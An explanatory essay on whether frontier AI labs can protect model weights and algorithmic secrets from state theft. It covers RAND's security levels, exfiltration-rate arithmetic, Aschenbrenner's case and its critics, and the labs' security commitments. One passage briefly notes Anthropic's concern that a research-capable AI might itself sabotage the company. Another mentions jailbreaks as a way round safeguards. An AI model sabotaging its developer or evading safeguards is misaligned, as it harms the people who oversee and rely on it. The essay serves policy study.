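# Whether frontier AI labs can withstand theft by states

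## What a state could steal, and how defences against it are graded

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training such a model costs a great deal, and a thief could copy much of what the money buys. Criminals and competitors might want it, and so might a state-level attacker, meaning an intelligence service or a group working for one, with ample money, staff and patience. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the labs could not keep out a determined state on their own. Judging that claim requires some idea of what there is to steal and a scale for rating how well a lab guards it.

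### Weights, secrets and answers

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, stored as one very large file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organisation, focuses on this file because it condenses the data, computing time and improvements in method that went into the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A competitor who wants to rebuild such a model has to gather all those inputs again, while a thief who has the file needs only the computers to run it and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the file itself. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that whoever holds the weights can also strip out the safety training, and that the lab no longer has any say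 in who uses the model or for what.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines them broadly to include techniques that improve a model after its main training or make a finished model cheaper to run. Such methods are valuable because they save computing power. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

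Stolen weights would give a state a working model immediately. Only a thief with chips, data and engineers can do much with a stolen method, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. Anyone who had stolen that technique before its publication could have made all their later language models markedly more usable.

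The size of what a thief wants to steal matters most to the defender. Frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, and a lab can limit how fast data leaves the machine that holds them. One of RAND's examples is a server that releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to get out. A thief could make do with a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises labs to assume that the useful content is at most a tenth of the file, which would still take about 28 years. A four-kilobyte note describing a training trick would take 36 seconds.

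Secrets sit in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. They found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to guard. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based, is compact enough that someone could have given it away at a party. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that each person sees only what the job requires. This is a heavier burden than locking up a file, because researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different teams. The measures at the top of the scale include a ban on remote work on the protected methods, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. A lab may reasonably guard its weights at a higher level than its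 secrets, so an outsider can infer little about one from a claim about the other.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without a break-in. The copier sends the model many questions through the ordinary product, collects the answers, and trains another model on them to imitate the original. Isolating the weights does not prevent this, so the lab has to monitor its customers. RAND recommends limiting how fast any one account can draw answers, and using software to look for odd patterns both within one user's sessions and across all users, since a serious copier will open many accounts. RAND reasonably lists distillation among the ways to attack a lab, but evidence that a competitor has distilled a model is not evidence that anyone has been inside the lab's network.

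### RAND's five levels

To grade protection of the weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government information-security specialists. It listed 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a lab needs against one of those classes, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

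| Level | Attacker it should stop | Staff and time for one operation | Budget | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a penetration test by an outside firm |
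| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; two-person approval for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; specialised hardware for every outside connection |
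| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation, and they exclude what the attacker already owns. An intelligence service that has spent decades collecting software flaws and tapping communications can use both again at little extra cost, so $10 million buys it far more than it would buy a newcomer. The SL3 row covers both syndicates and insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access. An insider has nothing like $1 million or ten colleagues, but starts with access that a syndicate lacks. RAND put the two together because defending against them takes a comparable investment.

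States appear on two rows, SL4 and SL5. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year. Only a handful of targets ever face an SL5 operation. A lab could therefore be safe from most of what foreign services do routinely and still lose its weights to one service that had made it a top priority. A claim that a lab is "secure against states" is unclear unless it specifies which level is meant.

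RAND offers its lists of measures as a rough calibration, not a standard that a lab can pass. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but agreed less as the levels rose. On the upper levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND is also more tentative about the highest level. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The levels are informed judgements, least settled at the top, where states operate, but they are still useful for showing gaps. A lab that lacks half the SL3 measures is probably not at SL3, and strength in one place does not make up for a hole in another. For example, a forgotten spare copy of the weights on a weaker server undoes much of the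 security work done elsewhere.

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that implementing all its measures would probably require help from the national security community. One obstacle is that labs sell access to their models over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The equipment a lab would need to serve customers while keeping its model weights under SL5 protection still needed development.

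The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from the labs, wants frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, specifies a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, it calls for the weights to be kept in enclaves whose outgoing connections have too little bandwidth to carry the weights away, even if the other defences fail.

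That draft does not settle RAND's point about government, because Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough or needs classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. They also concede that the narrow lines may rule out training a model across several distant sites. They began with items such as facilities and hardware because these take years to prepare. Even so, the Institute for Security and Technology, the task force's parent body, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the present course AI will probably be automating AI research before any lab has SL5. RAND's scale has meanwhile begun to turn into formal standards. The programme of a workshop held by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3.

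### Designing for an intruder who is already in

From SL3 upwards, RAND tells labs to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. Security engineers call this "assume breach", which means designing a system as if an attacker were already inside it. "Zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request afresh, wherever it comes from, rests on the same assumption. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* are based on the premise that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred".

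In practice, applying the rule means making a series of assumptions, for example that a researcher at a lab opened a malicious attachment last month, and that an attacker now controls her account and can do anything she can.

Whether the researcher's account gives the attacker access to the weights depends on the lab's security level. At SL2 the model's whole development team may have access, and there may be untracked copies on research servers, so the attacker may only have to look around. At SL3 the weights are kept in a few central places, and staff work with them through software that makes copying hard. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a tight limit on what comes out; at most 50 should work with them freely, on an isolated network that no storage device may enter or leave; and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Most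 employees are in none of these groups. If the researcher is in the first, the attacker can run experiments but is limited by the slow line described above. The attacker can still read all her notes and her team's code immediately, and only compartmentalisation limits how much of the lab's knowledge they contain.

Labs have to copy weights for some purposes, such as opening a new data centre. Under RAND's SL3 rules, several people must approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and the number of copies must be set in advance. An attacker who controls one account can therefore request a copy but cannot approve it. A reader's comment on Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* gives a general rule that the number of required approvals should exceed the number of moles expected in the worst case.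 Requiring two approvals stops one corrupted employee but not two who work together, and each additional approval slows down honest work.

The last question is whether a lab would notice a theft. SL3 calls for automatic alarms on unusual traffic, such as a jump in the volume of outgoing data or a connection that stays open too long, and for people who check samples by hand. A lab can also put a fake weights file on a server that no employee has reason to touch and raise the alarm when someone opens it, though RAND notes that many experts think such decoys are ineffective. Intruders who behave like ordinary users are harder to detect. A SecurityWeek article on NIST's guide to zero trust explains that a system that checks only whether a request fits the user's role may miss an attacker who stays within that role, while one that also compares the request with the user's recent activity has a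 better chance of catching stolen credentials. An attacker who reads only what the researcher would normally read may still set off no alarm, which is a particular problem for protecting secrets.

The engineer then supposes that the attacker also controls an approver, or has a zero-day (a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about) in the monitoring system itself. To guard against this, RAND recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

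"Assume breach" is a design rule, and a lab can follow it even if its staff are all loyal and its network is clean. The claim that foreign agents are actually inside the labs needs its own evidence, such as a prosecution or traces in a network. People easily confuse the two, and the NSA's phrase "has likely already occurred" adds to the confusion. The rule is justified because evidence of intrusions is usually poor. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that has found no intruder has therefore learned little about whether one is there. That is a good reason to design its defences as if one were, but it does not justify claiming that one is.

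## Aschenbrenner's case that labs cannot do it alone, and the replies

Aschenbrenner made his case in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could arrive by 2027, and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would follow before the end of the decade. He had worked at OpenAI. He also had a financial interest in the forecast. Kannegieter noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis.

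### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner writes in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and he thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. Once governments see this, he expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence service, and a state such as China to commit whatever the theft requires, including billions of dollars, thousands of staff and even special forces. He points out that attackers have already gone to great lengths for less valuable targets, breaking into an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection and taking 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

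Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs protected themselves like start-ups. Across the labs, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or barriers between teams. Staff kept their work on online services that were easy to hack, and talked about it at parties in San Francisco. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust from a former employee, but he could cite a published admission from Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected lab. It had drawn up a security scale from 0 to 4 and, by his account, placed itself at 0.

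He expected the labs to lose their secrets before their model weights. He thought stealing GPT-4 would have done China little good, but researchers were already working out the methods behind AGI, and he forecast that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China "in the next 12-24 months", which means by June 2026 at the latest. Weights would matter more as models came close to AGI. Protecting them takes new hardware and a different data centre design, which engineers would need years of trial and error to get right. If they started too late, the United States would come close to superintelligence with years of security work left. It would then have to either continue and in effect hand superintelligence to China, or wait and risk its lead.

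Aschenbrenner concludes that the work must start at once and that only a government can finish it. His proposed measures include data centres for training and running models that have no outside connection and are as secure as military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms built for handling secret material, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Several people would have to sign off before any code ran, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep testing the defences by trying to break in.

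Aschenbrenner thought labs would need government to protect their secrets only if a leading state made stealing them its first priority, and he did not believe China had yet done so. He thought private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage if they tried. Quantitative trading firms manage it, he pointed out, although an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. At any one lab, perhaps only dozens of people need the full details of a given breakthrough, and a company can vet and watch that many.

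For this last step he relies mainly on one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still take the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below ten percent. RAND's report, which Aschenbrenner calls the best public resource, supports only the milder conclusion that labs would probably need government help to reach SL5. His own example of the 22 million files shows that governments lose secrets too. He concedes this, but replies that only a government can vet people intensively, threaten leakers with prison and use what its own spies know. These are good reasons for a lab to want a government's help, but they don't show that a government has to run the lab.

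### What a stolen method is worth

Aschenbrenner estimated that American labs' secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. He assumed that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year, which is close to the historical rate for language models. At that rate, efficiency improves 10-fold in two years and 100-fold in four, so his range fits a lead of two to four years. A thief only six months behind would gain less than a factor of two from efficiency alone. Aschenbrenner would add the value of entirely new approaches, which he thought China might not find without stealing them. He also estimated that American export controls on chips raise Chinese computing costs perhaps threefold, a disadvantage that one year of leaked methods would cancel.

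Evidence from inside a lab now supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth of model capabilities. Faisal (2026) reports some of his figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability. The large gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning in 2024 as one of the methods the labs most needed to protect.

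Kaplan's evidence does not show that a thief could steal all this progress in a short note. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computing power, which Kaplan still calls perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If the benefit grows by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in scale, a state that can train at only a tenth of the larger scale would still multiply its efficiency by about 3.1, losing some of the secret's value but not most of it.

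Anthropic treats its methods as valuable. When METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers.

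### The theft of an automated researcher

Aschenbrenner worried most about weights being stolen after a lab has a model that can do AI research by itself but before it has used that model to build superintelligence. A thief who had been far behind could run many copies of the model to develop better models, which would in turn do better research. The American lead would vanish, and both sides would have reason to skip safety work because they would know that a few months could decide the outcome. In a worse version that national security professionals described to Harris and Harris (2025) for *America's Superintelligence Project*, China copies what it needs and then quietly sabotages the American lab while its own companies finish the work.

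The thief would need enough chips to run those copies, so a state that already has large data centres poses the greatest danger. Aschenbrenner also warns that labs may guard the machines used for training better than those that serve customers, although both hold the weights. His scenario was speculative in 2024 but has become less remote. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

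### "Fully penetrated"

Aschenbrenner argues from what states could do and would want to do. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in a passage Aschenbrenner quotes, went further. He assumed that all the American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. He argued that getting in would be easy, for instance by bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He mentions no incident or witness, and he calls the claim "my own assumption". Easy access makes a break-in more likely, but it is not evidence that one has happened, still less at every lab.

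Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, wrote in April 2025 that China had "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. They had interviewed over 100 specialists in the preceding year. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because all its work was probably being spied on. Harris and Harris do not identify these insiders or the stolen models, so outsiders cannot check the most serious allegation, and the joke is evidence only that people at the lab suspected spying. They also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, but a theft at one company does not establish that spies are inside all of them.

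### The price of tighter security

One objection to Aschenbrenner's programme is that it would slow American research. He replies that the problem is competition between the labs. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown loses ground to its competitors, but if every lab accepts it, the country keeps a lead that it would otherwise lose to theft. A former OpenAI researcher made a more cynical version of this point to Harris and Harris. He guessed that the company's leaders expected a light punishment at most for bad security, whereas they would lose their power and their chance of glory if they fell behind. Aschenbrenner adds that the government will demand strict security sooner or later, and that imposing it all at once when superintelligence is near would slow research far more than building it up gradually.

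The 10 percent is only an illustration, and it may be much too low. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people in the field strongly underestimate the delay. Researchers would have to wait for approvals before running experiments or using new tools, could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, and might not be free to use the newest models to speed up their work. Safety research might suffer more than other research, because much of it consists of testing how the most capable model available responds, and strict security forbids wide access to that model. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may need to export data that could reveal too much about the weights.

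How much delay is worth accepting depends on how fast a rival could move without stealing. Suppose China would advance at 60 percent of the American pace on its own. American labs would still pull away if they slowed down by 10 percent, but they would lose ground if they slowed down by half, even if China stole nothing. Aschenbrenner avoids this problem by comparing 90 percent of the present pace with a lead of zero, as if unprotected labs would lose their entire lead instantly. The Apollo researcher nevertheless calls the delay "a minimal price to pay" for keeping such dangerous technology secure. That seems right for a model that could do catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, but it is an argument about safety, and it holds even if the delay reduces the American lead.

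### Whether a lead can survive leaks

Others accept that secrets will leak but expect American labs to stay ahead by moving faster. Computing power lends this view some support. Anthropic, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, calls it "the most important ingredient" of frontier models and says that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. If a lab has ten times its rival's computing power and methods ten times as efficient, it keeps the tenfold advantage in computing power even if every method leaks.

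Aschenbrenner doubts that this advantage will last, because he thinks China may be able to build power stations and data centres faster. He also thinks the size of the lead matters, because one or two years would give a country time to make superintelligence safe, whereas one or two months would mean a headlong race. Russia, Iran and North Korea can steal too, and a lead over China would not stop a dangerous model from spreading to them.

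Good security would not guarantee the long lead Aschenbrenner wants. The Apollo researcher expects that if AGI comes soon, other Western groups and perhaps Chinese ones will build it within a year of the first, even if nobody can steal from the leader. On this view, security below the highest level is still useful because fewer parties can steal the model. A major intelligence service that stole it would at least have its own reasons to keep it from terrorists.

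### Whether the argument feeds the race

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) objects to treating AI as a matter of national security at all. It draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience accepts this. Governments can then take measures that normal politics would not allow. Nathan Sears studied ten cases, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, and found that states failed to deal with threats to humanity when concern for national survival prevailed. Deogin fears that Aschenbrenner's language will have the same effect on AI. Governments that believe they are in a race will race even if the rival is far behind, as the United States did over the supposed "missile gap" of the Cold War, and a country that gained a lead this way would find it hard to stop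 and use its lead to work on safety.

In a comment on the essay, Stephen Clare replied that Deogin attributes to a choice of narrative what Aschenbrenner attributes to incentives. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it, and would fear that the other was about to. Deogin thinks states might agree to one because none can be sure of winning. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Deogin has shown which incentive would prevail.

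Aschenbrenner and his critics agree more about security than the dispute suggests. Deogin accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights may be useful, and says that governments could easily pursue them through normal politics. The objection therefore counts against a secret national project to build superintelligence first, and hardly at all against guarding the labs. It applies in part to some of the stricter security measures. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe in an imminent contest for survival could justify almost anything, including nationalising labs and shutting out foreign researchers. He based his doubts about the 2027 date on the failures of 2024 models at reasoning, and later models have made much of that evidence out of date, but his warning about emergency powers does not depend on when the technology arrives.

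### Holding back until the labs are secure

Aschenbrenner's premise can also lead to the opposite policy. If China can take whatever the labs build, building it faster helps China too. Harris and Harris write that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose", although they still recommend a secure national effort. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) concludes that the United States should not let its labs push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. In *The Leopold Model: Analysis and Reactions*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, said he agreed with Aschenbrenner's essay most on lab security, but he thought it a mistake to advance frontier models faster. Better security was "necessary but not sufficient" to change his mind, because he was much less hopeful than Aschenbrenner that researchers could make superintelligence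 safe in the time a lead would give them.

Aschenbrenner had considered waiting but feared that the United States would lose its lead. Whether it would depends again on how much of China's progress comes from theft. If most of it does, a pause by American frontier labs slows China too, and the United States loses little of its lead. If Chinese labs advance mainly through their own work, they catch up during the pause. A single lab that pauses also falls behind its American competitors, so the policy works much better if the government imposes it on all American labs.

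Harjas's condition would probably mean a pause of years, compared with the six weeks or so by which Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make RAND's highest level attainable by 2028 or 2029, and extra money may not bring that date much closer. A lab could, for example, replace risky outside software with its own, but the Apollo researcher points out that new internal tools tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular, widely tested ones.

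## What the labs have promised, and which attackers they leave out

Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to start preparing for the strongest attackers at once. The labs have promised something narrower, and there is a good case for it. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets out a principle of "proportional protection", under which safeguards become stricter as models become more dangerous. If a model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the lab has to keep the weights from terrorists and criminals, but a state with its own weapons laboratories would learn little from them. Building data centres that can withstand states for such a model would slow the lab's research and prevent little harm.

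RAND also doubted that a company could reach SL5 without government help. Even a lab that did so would achieve little if a state could steal a similar model from a competitor. If the lab stopped work until it reached SL5, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This reasoning is strongest while several labs have similarly capable models, and weaker for a lab that is ahead, because a thief cannot get its best model or unpublished methods anywhere else.

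### Where Anthropic drew the line

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the policy's first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic said ASL-3 security should offer some defence even against states.

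Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, was more exact about the attackers. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. It therefore covered an intelligence service that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies, but not the same service spending a year recruiting one Anthropic engineer.

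Anthropic made this exclusion depend on the model. It expected further tests to confirm that a model under ASL-3 would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. The standard also covered only the weights. Anthropic says its wider security programme protects its other intellectual property, but ASL-3 contains no promise about algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner expected the labs to lose first.

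Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, ASL-3 had to protect against theft by Anthropic's own employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened this exception on 14 May 2025. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. ASL-3 still covers employees without such access, who are the least able to steal the weights.

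Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates. In the changelog, it argues that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards) is more likely to cause than a theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights in any case. ASL-3 security also applied to models able to do a junior researcher's work, but with those models Anthropic worried mainly that the AI itself might sabotage the company.

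The argument about weapons is reasonable. The argument about research is weaker, because a rival state would want a model that can replace junior researchers, and ASL-3 had to be enough until a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The exception also makes the rest of the promise harder to keep. A criminal gang that hijacks an engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can do, so a lab that cannot stop the engineer may not stop the gang either. RAND's SL3 includes protection against insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point despite the shared number.

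Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after the change. It had not established that the model needed this protection and called the step a precaution. Given the timing, Anthropic may have relaxed the requirement because it could not meet it, but outsiders cannot tell whether the controls in place in early May would have met the older wording.

### How the main controls work

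Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the most important ones. An employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

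Anthropic's staff computers run only approved programs. This blocks simple malware, but an attacker may still find a flaw in an approved program. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody can submit one under someone else's name. Claude helps review routine changes.

Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data the most unusual of the controls. Like the slow server in RAND's example, these limits make a large file slow to copy out, and the lab can block the transfer if it notices unusual traffic.

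The time needed to steal a model's weights depends heavily on the lab's limit on outgoing data. For example, a hypothetical 2-terabyte weights file contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it out in about 4.4 hours, or a single night. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 18.5 days. Compressing the file to a tenth of its size would cut that to less than two days. So would using ten machines that may each send 10 megabits per second, so the lab has to limit the total as well as each connection. Even at 10 megabits per second, a page of algorithmic secrets, at about 4 kilobytes, would get out in roughly three thousandths of a second.

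In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". It expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, and thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The control that would do most to slow a state was therefore unfinished when the ASL-3 security standard took effect. Anthropic also still had to reduce the number of exceptions to its rules. It had estimated that the standard would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security and related tasks, and reported 5.2 percent.

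### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Anthropic's policy commits it to stopping corporate espionage teams from stealing Claude's weights, but the company does not own all the computers that run Claude. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put the company in breach. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres, and Google competes with Anthropic directly. A senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights. The team could alter the access logs, walk up to a machine and copy its memory, which is very hard to prevent once someone has unlimited physical access.

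Habryka did not think this especially likely. He gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised protection it probably could not provide.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka's summary of a later message, Clinton said the May 2025 change dealt with the concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

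This answer works only if an executive at Amazon or Google counts as an Anthropic insider. Habryka thought almost nobody would read the policy that way. He estimated that the broad reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky then said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred instead to "systems that process model weights". On that narrower reading, Anthropic has to be able to stop most data centre staff from stealing the weights. Karnofsky guessed that they would find this quite difficult to do, but he was not confident.

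Habryka therefore showed that the policy was badly worded, but he did not prove a breach. Whether there was one depends on how the cloud companies protect the machines, which neither he nor the public could inspect. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version, and concluded that the policy probably should not have been so specific.

### From a commitment to a recommendation

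Until 2026, the policy said that if a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic could not provide it, the company would first try stopgaps, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. If no stopgap was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect the weights against "state-level adversaries".

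This promise was always conditional. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate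 AI research. Anthropic says of such recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Under the recommendation, a lab at the AI research threshold should be able to argue that even its chief executive could not misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, which covers a much wider range of insiders than ASL-3 did. The lab should also be able to argue that theft would not make groups backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 may be too low to support that second argument, because a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop.

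Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to research much stronger security. It also intends to log all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search the records for signs of intruders or disloyal staff. The company has made these goals public and promises to report its progress on them, but it can revise them. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had broadly achieved the first research goal, a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices". A prototype can show how much such practices would slow researchers down, but it does not protect the weights in everyday use.

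Some firmer promises remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the AI research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and it cannot match them. Neither promise applies in a close race between labs that are all poorly protected, which is when a state would have the widest choice of targets.

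### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise

Google DeepMind took a similar position before Anthropic's rewrite. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Readers can at least compare these levels with RAND's list of attackers. DeepMind addresses its recommendations to the whole industry, because one company's security does little for society if the others do not follow.

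The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is harder to compare because it doesn't match its High security standard to a RAND level. It requires this standard for models with High capability in areas such as biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, and describes it through general practices such as access management, monitoring and audits. For models with Critical capability, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

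In June 2024 OpenAI also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, to its board and to the board's safety and security committee. He knows how states choose and attack their targets, but he cannot give OpenAI the NSA's current intelligence or its powers to vet staff, which were Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting the government involved.

### The August 2026 admission and the training delay

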